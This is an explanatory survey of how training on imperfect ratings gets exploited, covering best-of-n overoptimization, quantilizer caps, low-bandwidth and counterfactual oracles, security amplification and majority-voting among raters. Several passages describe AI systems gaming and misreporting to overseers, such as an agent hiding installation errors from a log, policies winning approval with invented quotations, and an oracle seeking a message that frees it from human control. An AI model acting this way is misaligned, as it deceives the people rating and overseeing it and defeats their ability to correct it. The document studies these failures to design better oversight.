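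Suppose the chance that an output scores above t is 1/t³, so one output in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves normally, raises its average score by at least 10 points for a penalty of about 0.15 nats. If it uses outputs that score above a million, it needs them only once in 100,000 times for the same gain, and the penalty falls to about 0.0003 nats. The policy can keep raising its average score while the penalty shrinks to almost nothing, without improving its ordinary outputs.

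This strategy incurs a large penalty when scores are light-tailed. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, outputs scoring above 1,000 would be so rare that producing them 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality grows without limit as the developer weakens the penalty.

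Whether errors are independent of quality matters as much as the tails do. In one of their examples, the score is exactly right for very good and very bad outputs but has large random errors for mediocre ones. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre outputs with lucky errors, so strong selection does no better than the base policy. Human raters' errors are also unlikely to be independent of quality. For instance, the invented quotation in the bridge example wins approval by supporting a false answer, and a truthful answer wouldn't need it.

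Capped selection has a related weakness. Kwa and colleagues also studied picking at random from all outputs above some score, which is what a quantilizer does. If errors in the score are independent of quality and have much heavier tails than quality does, average quality returns to the base policy's level as the threshold rises. The cap still limits harm, but selection no longer improves average quality.

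Researchers looked for heavy tails in two publicly available reward models. The scores of the larger model, Starling 7B, looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. A targeted search for texts with very high scores also found little to exploit. A policy that gave the highest-scoring text from that search 1% of the time would move about 13 nats from the base policy and raise its average score by only about 0.02 points. The search couldn't cover every possible text, so it doesn't rule out heavy tails.

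These results suggest that heavy tails don't explain the decline in quality that Gao and colleagues measured in their simulations. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and quality is the more likely explanation. They acknowledge that their theorem shows only that the bad policies exist, and that which policies training finds depends on how it proceeds.

A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed failure by limiting the score's range. Human ratings on a fixed scale are already limited, but the scores of a reward model fitted to comparisons aren't, because they can keep rising as the predicted chance of winning approaches 100%. But limiting the range doesn't change the ranking, so an exploit that always wins will still rank first.

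### How errors grow with n, and a stronger penalty

The cap also helps explain why best-of-n gets worse when a developer draws too many outputs. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the method with an imperfect reward model. It measures the model's typical error as the square root of its average squared error on the base policy's outputs. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy, so the average squared error on the selected outputs can be at most n times as large. The typical error can therefore grow with the square root of n.

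How much a developer can gain depends on coverage, or how likely the base policy is to produce good outputs. Huang and colleagues measure coverage with a number C, the average factor by which a target policy raises the probability of the outputs it gives. A lower C means better coverage. If one in 20 of the base policy's answers is correct, and the target policy gives only correct answers, in the same proportions relative to each other, then C is 20.

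For scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, best-of-n falls short of the target policy's quality by at most about

C × log(1/ε) / n + ε√n.

The first term shrinks as n grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second term grows, because more draws also include more outputs that the reward model overrates. Huang and colleagues proved that this decline in quality does occur in some cases. They also proved that even with the best choice of n, the shortfall in some cases is proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves one proportional to ε. If the error ε is 0.001 and everything else is equal, the shortfall is 0.01 instead of 0.001.

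Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with one based on chi-squared divergence, which is half the average, over the base policy's outputs, of (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)². Because of the square, a large increase in any output's probability is very expensive. The ideal policy under this penalty gives each output a probability of

π₀(y) × max(0, β × (score of y − λ)),

where β is again the optimization pressure and λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Outputs that score below the cutoff disappear, as with a quantilizer, and the rest gain in proportion to how far they are above it. Under a KL penalty, an output's odds grow exponentially with its score.

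The difference is large for rare exploits. Suppose the 1-in-1,000 exploit scores 1 and every other output scores 0.5. At β = 10, the ideal policy produces the exploit 13% of the time under a KL penalty and 0.6% under a chi-squared penalty. At β = 20, the figures are 96% and 1.1%. This isn't a fair comparison, because the same β doesn't mean the same gain from good outputs under both penalties, but the risk grows much faster with β under a KL penalty.

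To apply the penalty without retraining, Huang and colleagues draw n outputs and use their scores to estimate the cutoff. They then accept each output with a probability that depends on how far its score is above the cutoff. β, rather than the number of draws, sets the optimization pressure, so extra draws only bring the result closer to the same ideal policy. Quality can still fall slightly as n grows, but not below a guaranteed minimum.

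They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with about 20,000 answers per problem from each base policy. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base policy, using up to 8,192 answers per problem and either the smallest or the largest of four reward models.

| Base policy | Smallest reward model: best-of-n | Smallest: chi-squared | Largest reward model: best-of-n | Largest: chi-squared |
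|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-n made every base policy worse, while the chi-squared method prevented the decline and sometimes brought a small gain. With the largest reward model, best-of-n did at least as well as the chi-squared method, and much better for Mistral-7B. The comparison gives the chi-squared method an advantage, because Huang and colleagues report its results at the penalty strength that worked best but fixed n at 8,192. When they chose n well, best-of-n performed similarly. They expect this on tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, because in theory a well-chosen n gives near-optimal results on such tasks.

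Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* about a softer version of best-of-n, which picks one of the n outputs at random but favors those with higher scores. The randomness reduced overoptimization most when the reward model was poor.

For human raters, the main obstacle is choosing how strong to make the penalty, because the best strength depends on ε and C, which a developer usually doesn't know. Fresh ratings don't reveal the rater's own mistakes, so the reward model looks more accurate than it is and the developer chooses a penalty that is too weak.

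### Where the guarantees run out

A cap on selection guarantees little if the base policy already produces many exploits. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, more than a fifth of the model's answers before training were wrong but convincing enough to win approval. A cap of 5 would let exploits become up to five times as common, so every answer could be an exploit without violating the guarantee. MIRI likewise warns in its announcement that quantilizers depend strongly on the choice of base policy.

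A developer therefore needs to know how common exploits are in the base policy, and the usual raters can't measure this because the exploits fool them. More careful expert reviewers could check a random sample instead. If they found no exploits in 3,000 outputs, the developer could be about 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. A cap of 64 would then keep exploits below 6.4% of selected outputs. To keep them below 1%, the experts would have to find none in about 19,000 outputs. This is expensive, but the experts need to check only the base policy, and the result covers any later rater under the same cap.

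Repeated rounds of selection weaken the guarantee much faster. Developers often train a model on selected outputs and then select again from the new model's outputs. Beirami and colleagues note that Llama 2's training used best-of-n outputs in this way. If each round picks the best of 64 and the new model faithfully reproduces the selected outputs, three rounds can make an exploit up to 64 × 64 × 64 = 262,144 times as common. With the same rater throughout, this has the same effect as a single round of best-of-262,144. An exploit that started at one in a million reaches 0.006% after one round, 0.4% after two and 23% after three.

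The same multiplication can happen within a single task. If a model writes 20 replies in a conversation and the developer picks the best of 4 for each, a particular sequence of replies can become about a trillion times as likely. MIRI's announcement mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. In both cases, the developer can fix the problem by setting one cap for the whole process, measured against the original base policy. Three rounds that share a cap of 64 can each use only a factor of 4, so the developer gives up most of the benefit of repeating them.

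A cap also reduces capability, because it limits rare good outputs as much as rare exploits. If the base policy finds a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts, a selector with a cap of 64 returns one at most 0.64% of the time, even if the rater recognizes correct proofs perfectly. Capping therefore works best when good outputs are much more common than exploits. Suppose 5% of the base policy's outputs are excellent, and 0.1% are exploits that the rater likes even more. A quantilizer that uses the top 5% returns an excellent output 98% of the time and an exploit 2% of the time. On a harder task, where only 0.1% of outputs are excellent, using the top 0.2% returns an exploit half the time. A stricter cutoff increases the share of exploits, and a looser one mostly adds ordinary outputs.

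## What theory says about short outputs and small questions

A developer can limit what reaches the rater instead of limiting how hard training selects for approval. The model might have to pick from a short list of answers, or each rater might see only a small piece of the work. A short enough answer leaves no room for a manipulative argument, even if the model is far cleverer than the rater. But nobody knows how short the answer must be, and a rater who sees less may miss the detail that shows an output is bad.

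### A list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, study oracles, which are AIs that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it gets the highest possible reward for escaping human control, and at least one message would lead its users to release it. Such an oracle will send that message if it can write anything.

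The low-bandwidth oracle must choose its answer from a list that its users write in advance. The users can estimate the length in bits of the shortest harmful message and permit only shorter ones. At the extreme, the oracle can answer only yes or no. Its goals may still favor escape, but it can't send the message that would free it. As long as the list contains no harmful messages, the users don't have to resist persuasion or know the oracle's goals.

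The reward must also depend on one question at a time. Otherwise the oracle could spread a harmful message over several answers that are each harmless alone. In a one-question episode, the users might ask which stock on a list will do best over the next week, reward the oracle by how its pick ranked, from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst, and then end the episode.

Using several oracles can bring the problem back. Suppose the users trust any 5-bit message, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. But even if all 32 short messages are safe, one of the 1,024 combinations may not be. If the users can check the first half of the answer by itself, they can reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second, so the first oracle gains nothing from a harmful combination.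 If they can check only the complete answer, neither oracle has been rewarded yet when the users read it, so each has a reason to supply half of a message that frees them both.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that break into small parts, so that users can verify each part before going on to the next. Ratings often don't work this way. If a rater gives one score to a whole conversation, the model can build up an effect over many replies, even if each reply is short.

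A short list doesn't make the answers true, either. If a prediction influences events, the oracle can choose an answer that it can make true by giving it. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated companies whose profits were 70% of what they would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the published forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 after a forecast of 6. For the same company, a forecast of 10.5 comes exactly true, so a system rewarded for accurate published forecasts would learn to inflate them.

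Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, avoids this incentive. It earns a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer and an automatic process compares the answer with what happened. It can write at any length, because influencing readers never earns it a reward. But it needs an automatic check, and developers rely on raters mainly when they don't have one.

For questions without a clear measure of success, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest comparisons. A funder could back the research project that the oracle picks from a list, along with a random one from the same list, and people could judge how much better the oracle's project did. This brings back the approval gap, because the oracle now benefits from picking the project that will look most impressive. The list still limits the damage, because if it has 32 projects, the oracle can make the most misleading one at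 most 32 times as likely to be chosen as it would be at random.

### Bits of text and bits of selection

That limit resembles the quantilizer's cap. In general, an optimizer that can send only n bits scores about as well on whatever measure it maximizes as a quantilizer with q = 2^−n. For 6 bits, that quantilizer picks from the top 1/64 of options.

Suppose the optimizer and the receiver share a numbered list of random outputs from the base policy. With 6 bits, the optimizer can name any of the first 64 outputs, and it picks the highest-scoring one. There is about a 63% chance that at least one of the 64 is in the top 64th of the base policy's outputs. With two more bits, the optimizer can choose among 256 outputs, and the chance rises to 98%. So an optimizer with 8 bits almost always does as well as a quantilizer that uses the top 64th.

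In the other direction, suppose the base policy would produce the optimizer's best 6-bit message at least once in 64 attempts. Everything in the top 64th of the base policy's outputs then scores at least as high as that message, so a quantilizer that samples from the top 64th always does at least as well as the optimizer. If the base policy would produce the message only once in 256 attempts, the quantilizer has to use the top 256th to be sure of matching the optimizer.

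The two are therefore equivalent to within a few bits, as long as the base policy isn't too unlikely to produce the short messages. If it is very unlikely to produce a short answer, training it to give that answer can take a lot of selection. For example, if the base policy answers "yes" to some question once in 1,000 times, training it to always answer "yes" applies about 10 bits of selection to a one-bit answer.

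More often, the text contains much more information than the selection provides. Typical English carries roughly 2.6 bits per word, so a 300-word answer carries about 790 bits. Best-of-64 applies only 6 bits of selection to it, the same as for a one-word answer. The other 784 bits come from the base policy, which generated all 64 drafts independently of the rater's approval.

Like the quantilizer's cap, this accounting only helps if the base policy is benign. A model that plans its answers to win the rater over could use all 790 bits for persuasion. A limit on length would stop this, but a cap on the final selection wouldn't. But anyone who believes an AI could do serious harm with n well-chosen bits has the same reason to distrust a quantilizer with q = 2^−n.

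### Security amplification

Christiano's plan for making overseers harder to manipulate, security amplification, relies on small questions instead of short answers. He contrasts it with reliability amplification, which deals with random failures. If three people each fail on 1% of days, for unrelated reasons, at least two fail on the same day only about 0.03% of the time, so a group that follows its majority is far more reliable than any member. But the members who haven't failed need to agree. Voting doesn't help if a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and people who give different good answers can't recognize each other's as good.

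Voting also doesn't help against an argument that reliably misleads a certain kind of person. Ten copies of that person would all fall for it, which is the extreme case of correlated error. Security amplification is meant to keep anyone from seeing the whole argument. Each member of the group receives a small question, splits it into smaller ones for other members, and combines their answers.

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) use a similar structure, combining solutions to easier subproblems to train models on tasks too complicated for a person to evaluate directly. Security amplification adds a limit on what each person may see.

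Christiano defines an attack as a series of messages that makes someone stop behaving cooperatively. If a group can break every question into pieces simpler than the simplest attack on one member, then no member ever sees an attack, and a successful attack on the group has to be more complex than one on an individual. He hopes that building groups out of groups would raise the required complexity until no attacker could find an attack.

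He measures the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

where µ(Q) is the probability that a person picking questions at random, without bad intentions, would come up with Q. Using logarithms to base 2, a question with a probability of one in 1,000 has a complexity of about 10 bits. A long but ordinary question can be simpler than a short, strange one.

Christiano measures the complexity of a process that produces questions with probabilities η(Q) by the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)). This is the logarithm of the ratio that a quantilizer caps. If µ is the base policy, best-of-64 has a complexity of at most 6 bits, however long its outputs are, because the measure depends on the amount of selection.

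The proposal works only if splitting a question makes it simpler. Christiano partly builds this into µ by supposing that, half the time, the person picks a random question and then takes one of its subquestions. If each question leads to 16 subquestions, a subquestion gets at least 1/32 of the combined probability of all the questions that lead to it. For example, "When did this happen?" comes up when someone asks whether an event helped cause the Great Depression or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu.

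Suppose 64 questions, each with a complexity of 40 bits, lead to the same subquestion. The subquestion is then at least 64/32 = 2 times as probable as any one of them, so its complexity is at most 39 bits. If only one question leads to it, we know only that its complexity is at most 45 bits, so it may be more complex than the original question. To guarantee a simpler subquestion, a split has to discard about five bits of information about the original question. Christiano expects that researchers will need a better definition of complexity.

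He also made a rough guess at how complex the simplest attack is. Ten people who each write a question every 30 seconds could produce about 2 million a year. He suspected that if they looked for attacks instead of writing at random, they would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often, so a team could test directly whether 10^8 random questions contain an attack. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10^8 questions (about 27 bits) contain no attack and fairly unsafe assuming the same for numbers like 10^30 (about 100 bits), and he didn't know where in between attacks would begin to appear. Testing can't narrow that range much, since even at the most favorable rate ten people would cover the equivalent of only 2 billion random questions a year.

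These guesses are about a careful, well-briefed overseer who stops cooperating altogether. Getting one false claim past a hurried rater takes far less selection. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, more than a fifth of the model's answers before training were wrong but approved, so finding one takes about two bits. Finding the invented quotation in the bridge example takes fewer than six. So even if Christiano is right that 27 bits is safe against attacks, it is far too many to be safe against ordinary exploits.

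Christiano also considers arguments that are more convincing than they should be. To judge such an argument, some members of the group would ask whether a conclusion follows from two premises, while others held the text of all three statements. They would do this instead of reading the argument and relying on their intuition. This could fail if a single step is misleading, though the group can then split that step further. It could also fail if the list of steps looks sound but isn't.

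In the worst case, an argument is convincing, so is a summary of how the group judged it, so is a summary of that judgment, and so on at every level. No amount of splitting would expose such an argument. Christiano found it hard to think of a plainly wrong argument like this, and he wasn't sure that one that passed every check should count as a mistake. His difficulty is weak evidence that none exists, because the worry is about arguments from systems much cleverer than the people checking them.

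### How little each person would see

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders calls the person in this scheme a low-bandwidth overseer. This overseer may look only at inputs from a fixed, finite set, but can pass other material along without looking at it. A high-bandwidth overseer can spend from 15 minutes to a day looking at anything relevant. Saunders calculates that Christiano's two figures, 10^8 and 10^30, taken as sizes for the set, would correspond to 10 and 38 words of typical English, or to 6 and 24 pixels of an image with 16 shades of gray.

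By the same measure, there are around 10^237 possible 300-word arguments. Even an overseer who could read 38 words at a time, a size that Christiano considers unsafe, would see only about an eighth of such an argument. At 10 words, the group would have to divide it into 30 pieces. The limit is on the number of possible inputs, so the set could in principle include long documents, but somebody would have to check each one first.

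Because the set of permitted inputs is finite, a lookup table could also replace the overseer. Researchers would fill it in by recording a person's response to every input. At 30 seconds per response, ten people could complete a table with 10^8 entries in about 40 years, and a larger team could do it sooner. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a group of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it. The skill has to come from how the group splits questions and combines answers, so people would first have to work out explicitly how to reason well about the task.

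Christiano largely accepts this. He hopes that a small core of simple responses, used often enough, can support reasoning of any sophistication. If the approach works, he thought it was about equally likely that people would understand this core explicitly or that it would be a messy one learned from human behavior. He also argued that a person answering small questions can still express far more than programmers could write by hand.

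### What splitting loses

People have skills that they can use only on a whole task. A translator knows things about French that come to mind only when they read a full sentence, and they couldn't write all of it down for someone who sees one word at a time. Saunders credits Wei Dai with the broader point that a group of low-bandwidth overseers wouldn't reason as people do, because it couldn't use this kind of knowledge. Similarly, a rater who reads a whole answer may notice that it is sarcastic, or that every sentence is true but the overall impression is false, while thirty people who each read ten words would probably miss this.

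Christiano's reply is to keep splitting tasks and accept that the group will be worse at some of them. The group could make up for lost skills by learning to use outside sources, such as a dictionary or a human translator. But a translator who reads the whole text is exposed to any manipulation it contains, so the group has to decide how much to trust the translator.

Christiano also thinks that people can split more into smaller questions than they expect. Saunders quotes his account of a game in which two debaters argue before a judge about what an image shows. One might say that it's a cat because it has pointed ears, then defend that by saying that two lines meet at a 60-degree angle near the left ear, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily.

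Three informal rounds are very little evidence. The game also suits the method unusually well because every dispute ends in a pixel that anyone can check, which isn't true of a dispute about whether an apology sounds sincere.

Another problem is that small questions can each be safe but unsafe in combination. Saunders gives the example of a group that splits "What should I do for this user?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to those values?" The split looks harmless, but it can go wrong because whoever answers the second question optimizes for the answer to the first, which may be rough and mistaken.

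An attacker might even hide a program in the input. Computers run programs by carrying out simple instructions on small pieces of data, and a group that works the same way could run the attacker's program without any member seeing enough to notice. Limiting what each member sees protects the members, but it can make the group less able to recognize an attack.

*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* makes the more general objection that no concrete version of the scheme seems to work in all its parts at once. Christiano's answers to one difficulty tend to make others worse.

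More recently, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks* proposed training a model to split tasks itself. Each subtask has to be simple enough for a weaker model, and the splitting model is rewarded when the recombined solution is correct. One of the project's central questions is whether good behavior on the subtasks carries over to the whole task. If developers rewarded a rater's approval instead of correctness, training would favor any way of splitting the task that hid its flaws from the rater.

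### What the rater doesn't see

A rater with a limited view can also reward a policy for doing badly out of sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out when training will encourage this. In their model, the policy produces a course of events s, but the rater sees only an observation o, such as a log file. The rater forms beliefs about what happened and judges the result by its average value under those beliefs:

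apparent value of s = sum over all possible s′ of B(s′ | o) × G(s′).

Here B(s′ | o) is the probability that the rater assigns to s′ after seeing o, and G(s′) is the true value of s′. Standard training assumes that the rater sees everything, so it treats the apparent value as the true one.

The rater overestimates some courses of events and underestimates others. For any policy, the average apparent value minus the average true value equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. If the policy that looks best differs from the truly best policy, it looks better but is worse, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger. It must therefore have more overestimation on average than the truly best policy, less underestimation, or both.

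Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, in which the policy sacrifices quality to make its good work more visible. Their theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, but it doesn't require the policy to intend to deceive.

When answers are either right or wrong, the average overestimation is the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved. So if training increases approval without improving accuracy, raters must be approving more wrong answers, rejecting fewer right ones, or both. Wen and colleagues found that raters approved more wrong answers.

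In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 points, a failure with a visible error −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0, and half of all attempts succeed. An attempt is then worth 0.5 points on average if the agent leaves errors visible and 0 if it hides them.

A rater who sees nothing in the log about the installation can't tell a hidden failure from no attempt. If they think there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, they value the empty log at −1.2 points. Hiding errors then appears to be worth an average of 2.4 points, and training will favor it. If they instead think the chance is 90%, hiding errors appears to be worth only 0.3 points, and training will favor the honest policy.

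But suspicion can backfire. In another example, the software prints nothing when it installs correctly, so an empty log could mean that the installation succeeded or that the policy never attempted it. A suspicious rater gives the empty log a low rating, and the policy learns to print a long, detailed log that the rater would rather not read. Telling raters to distrust missing output would help in the first example but do harm in the second.

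The missing information leads to wrong ratings when the rater has mistaken beliefs about the policy's behavior. A rater who knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly could rate it correctly on average without seeing anything. Real raters can't do this, partly because the policy keeps changing during training.

A developer who knew what the rater saw and believed could try to infer each outcome's true value from the ratings, but even unlimited ratings may not be enough. Suppose two outcomes look the same to the rater, who thinks they are equally likely and values what they see at 2 points. The rating would be the same whether each outcome is worth 2 or one is worth 10 and the other −6. A learning system that guesses wrong could then pursue the worse outcome.

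Lang and colleagues model the value of a course of events as the sum of the rewards for the states it passes through. They prove that, apart from a constant, the only changes to those rewards that can't be detected from the ratings are those whose effect on value averages to zero, under the rater's beliefs, for every possible observation. If no such change exists, the ratings determine the true values, and small errors about the rater's beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred values.

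The researchers tested the correction on four versions of the software examples, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard training never found the best action. Training that accounted for the rater's limited view found it in three versions, but the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck because the ratings hadn't fully determined the values. Real people's beliefs are much harder to specify and differ from person to person.

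Lang and colleagues mention two alternatives to modeling raters' beliefs. Developers could combine cheap ratings based on partial information with some expensive ratings from people who see everything, or they could let raters question the model about what they can't see. The second option depends on the model answering truthfully, which researchers don't yet know how to ensure.

Developers should limit how much text the model writes, but give raters as much access as possible to evidence that the model can't alter or select. In the bridge example, cutting the model's text protects the rater from the invented quotation, but the rater still needs the newspaper archive to find the right date.

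## What theory says about pooling and randomly assigning raters

Developers can also protect training by choosing who rates each output and how to combine several people's ratings. Pooling ratings filters out mistakes that only a minority of raters would make, but it makes approval more certain when most raters would make the same mistake. If developers assign raters at random and hide the assignment from the policy, the policy no longer gains by targeting one person's weaknesses, though it can still gain from anything that fools most people.

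### When a majority beats one rater

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published the first jury theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives its modern form. Suppose one of two answers is correct, and each voter independently picks it with the same probability, which is above one half. Then the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches 100%.

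Suppose an exploit fools each rater with probability 0.3, independently. It fools a majority of five when it fools at least three of them, which has a probability of

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16.

For a majority of 15 raters, the probability is about 5%. But if the exploit fools each rater with probability 0.7, it fools a majority of five raters 84% of the time and a majority of 15 raters 95% of the time.

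Pooling therefore makes training favor the second exploit more strongly. That exploit succeeds a little over twice as often as the first with a single rater, and 19 times as often with a majority vote of 15 raters.

Whether pooling helps overall depends on the mix of wrong outputs. If 90% of them are like the first exploit and 10% like the second, one rater accepts 34% of wrong outputs and a majority vote of 15 raters accepts 14%. If training for approval then changes the mix so that 80% are like the second, one rater accepts 62% and the majority vote accepts 77%.

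Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved, under weaker premises than Condorcet's, that large groups are fallible but better than small ones. In the encyclopedia's version, voters can be worse than chance on some questions, but their probability of being right must exceed one half by any given margin at least as often as it falls short by that margin. The wrong outputs in the example meet this condition before training and violate it afterwards. Optimizing for approval tends to break the condition because it searches for the outputs that raters usually get wrong.

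### Shared evidence

Raters can make the same mistake without speaking to each other. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) gives the example of a jury that convicts an innocent person whose hair the wind blew to the crime scene. Adding jurors would make the majority's interpretation of the evidence more reliable, but every juror would still be relying on the same misleading evidence. Dietrich and List proved that as jurors are added, the majority's chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading, which is usually below 100%.

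For example, suppose the evidence is misleading in 10% of cases, and each juror interprets it as an ideal observer would 80% of the time. One juror is right 74% of the time, and a majority of 15 is right about 90% of the time, which is almost the limit. Someone who treated the jurors as independent, each with a 74% chance of being right, would expect that majority to be right 98% of the time.

Raters are in a worse position than jurors because the policy writes much of the evidence they see. As training reinforces persuasive errors, that evidence becomes misleading more often.

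### The floor on averaging

The same limit applies to averages of scores. If each rater's error has variance σ², and any two raters' errors have correlation ρ, the average error of k raters has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Adding raters shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below ρσ². Suppose each rater is typically off by 2 points on a 10-point scale and the correlation is 0.2. The average of five raters is typically off by 1.2 points, and the average of 20 by 0.98. Adding more raters can't bring the typical error below 0.89.

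Equivalently, k correlated raters are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is never more than 1/ρ. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for model judges. Ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each right about 92% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

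With errors this correlated, voting may do little better than the best single judge, or even do worse. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge beat the panel. Human raters may share fewer errors than model judges do, which annotation studies could test.

A low average correlation doesn't prove that a panel is safe, either. Hossain and colleagues constructed a test in which a susceptible subgroup of judges often caused the majority to reach the wrong verdict. As these failures became more common, the measured correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The panel then appeared to be worth 6.0 independent judges instead of 3.4, although its majority verdicts had become less reliable.

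The formula also covers only how much errors vary around their average. If every rater overrates invented quotations by 2 points, the pooled score will be 2 points too high no matter how many raters the developer hires.

### Mean, median or lowest score

Rules for combining ratings differ in how many captured raters they tolerate. A captured rater approves an exploit regardless of its quality. The table compares rules for five raters who independently vote yes or no. The median of these votes is the majority's verdict, and the lowest score is a yes only if all five raters vote yes. The last three columns give an output's average reward as a percentage of the maximum.

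| Rule | Captured raters tolerated | Good output that each rater approves 90% of the time | Exploit that fools each rater 30% of the time | Exploit that fools each rater 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | None, but each adds only 20 points | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| Median (majority) | 2 | 99% | 16% | 84% |
| At least four of five | 3 | 92% | 3% | 53% |
| Lowest score (unanimity) | 4 | 59% | 0.2% | 17% |

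Requiring unanimity protects best against the more widely shared exploit, but it rejects 41% of good outputs, and would reject 79% with 15 raters. Requiring agreement from at least three quarters of raters would still discard more than half of Hossain and colleagues' data, because their ten judges reached that level on only 969 of 2,000 pairs.

These figures hold only if the raters' errors are independent. If the exploit fools all five raters together 70% of the time, because none of them can check a certain kind of claim, it succeeds 70% of the time under every rule in the table.

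On a numerical scale, one captured rater can raise the mean more easily than the median or the lowest score. If four raters give an exploit 3 points and a captured rater gives it 10, the mean rises to 4.4 while the median and the lowest score stay at 3. If the scale has no upper limit, one captured rater can raise the mean as far as they like.

Taking the median discards a minority's scores even when the minority is right. Suppose that in the bridge example, three raters give the false answer 8 points and two who have checked the newspaper archive give it 0. The median is 8, the mean is 4.8 and the lowest score is 0. Using the lowest score works well when a few raters can spot serious errors and rarely raise false alarms, but it lets a single mistaken or hostile rater block any output.

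### Hidden assignment and rotation

Suppose there are ten raters, and for each one there is an exploit that fools that rater 90% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A policy that is given the rater's identity in advance can use the matching exploit and win approval 90% of the time. If the developer instead picks the rater at random after the policy has produced its output, each of these exploits wins approval only 18% of the time, so a correct answer that raters approve 60% of the time is a better strategy. But training would still favor an exploit that fools every rater 70% of the time over the correct answer.

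Random assignment works only if the policy can't infer who the rater is. If the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, the prompt may reveal their opinions, and a long conversation reveals more. Shapira and colleagues suggested having one person write the prompt and another rate the answer to reduce sycophancy, and this separation also removes these clues.

On average, a randomly chosen rater gives the same reward as the mean of the whole pool, so random assignment has the same weaknesses as the mean. Random assignment needs a tenth as many ratings as having all ten people rate every output, but each reward is noisier. A developer who wants more protection can pick several raters at random for each output and use their median or lowest score.

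Rotation means replacing the raters between rounds of training. It helps because an exploit has to fool each new group to keep spreading. As calculated earlier, three rounds of best-of-64 with the same rater can raise an exploit from one in a million outputs to 23%. If the exploit fools only the first round's rater and the next two are indifferent to it, it stays at about 0.006%. If the next two dislike it, it becomes even rarer. But if the exploit fools all three raters, it reaches 23% despite the rotation.

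Rotation, like unanimity, can suppress good outputs that one group dislikes. It also helps less if the developer keeps using a reward model trained mostly on earlier raters' judgments, because the policy can still exploit those raters' weaknesses.

If approval drops sharply when new raters arrive, the policy has probably learned something specific to the old ones. If approval doesn't drop, the policy may have improved, or it may have found an exploit that works on both groups.

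### What a reward model learns from anonymous ratings

Developers usually train a reward model on everyone's comparisons combined, without including who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the rater's identity *hidden context*, meaning information that affects the ratings but isn't an input to the reward model. They proved that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks outputs by Borda count. An output's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another output, so it reflects how often people prefer something but not how much it matters to them.

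In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users are from high-income families. These users slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less, even though the students who need it lose a great deal. If 80% of users each lose 1 point from seeing the information and 20% each gain 10, showing it is worth 1.2 points per user on average, but users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

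Raters' expertise can also be hidden context. Suppose one in five raters can check a newspaper archive, and the rest prefer an answer containing an invented quotation. The reward model then learns to score the false answer higher. A developer who records which rater gave each rating can give the informed raters more weight.

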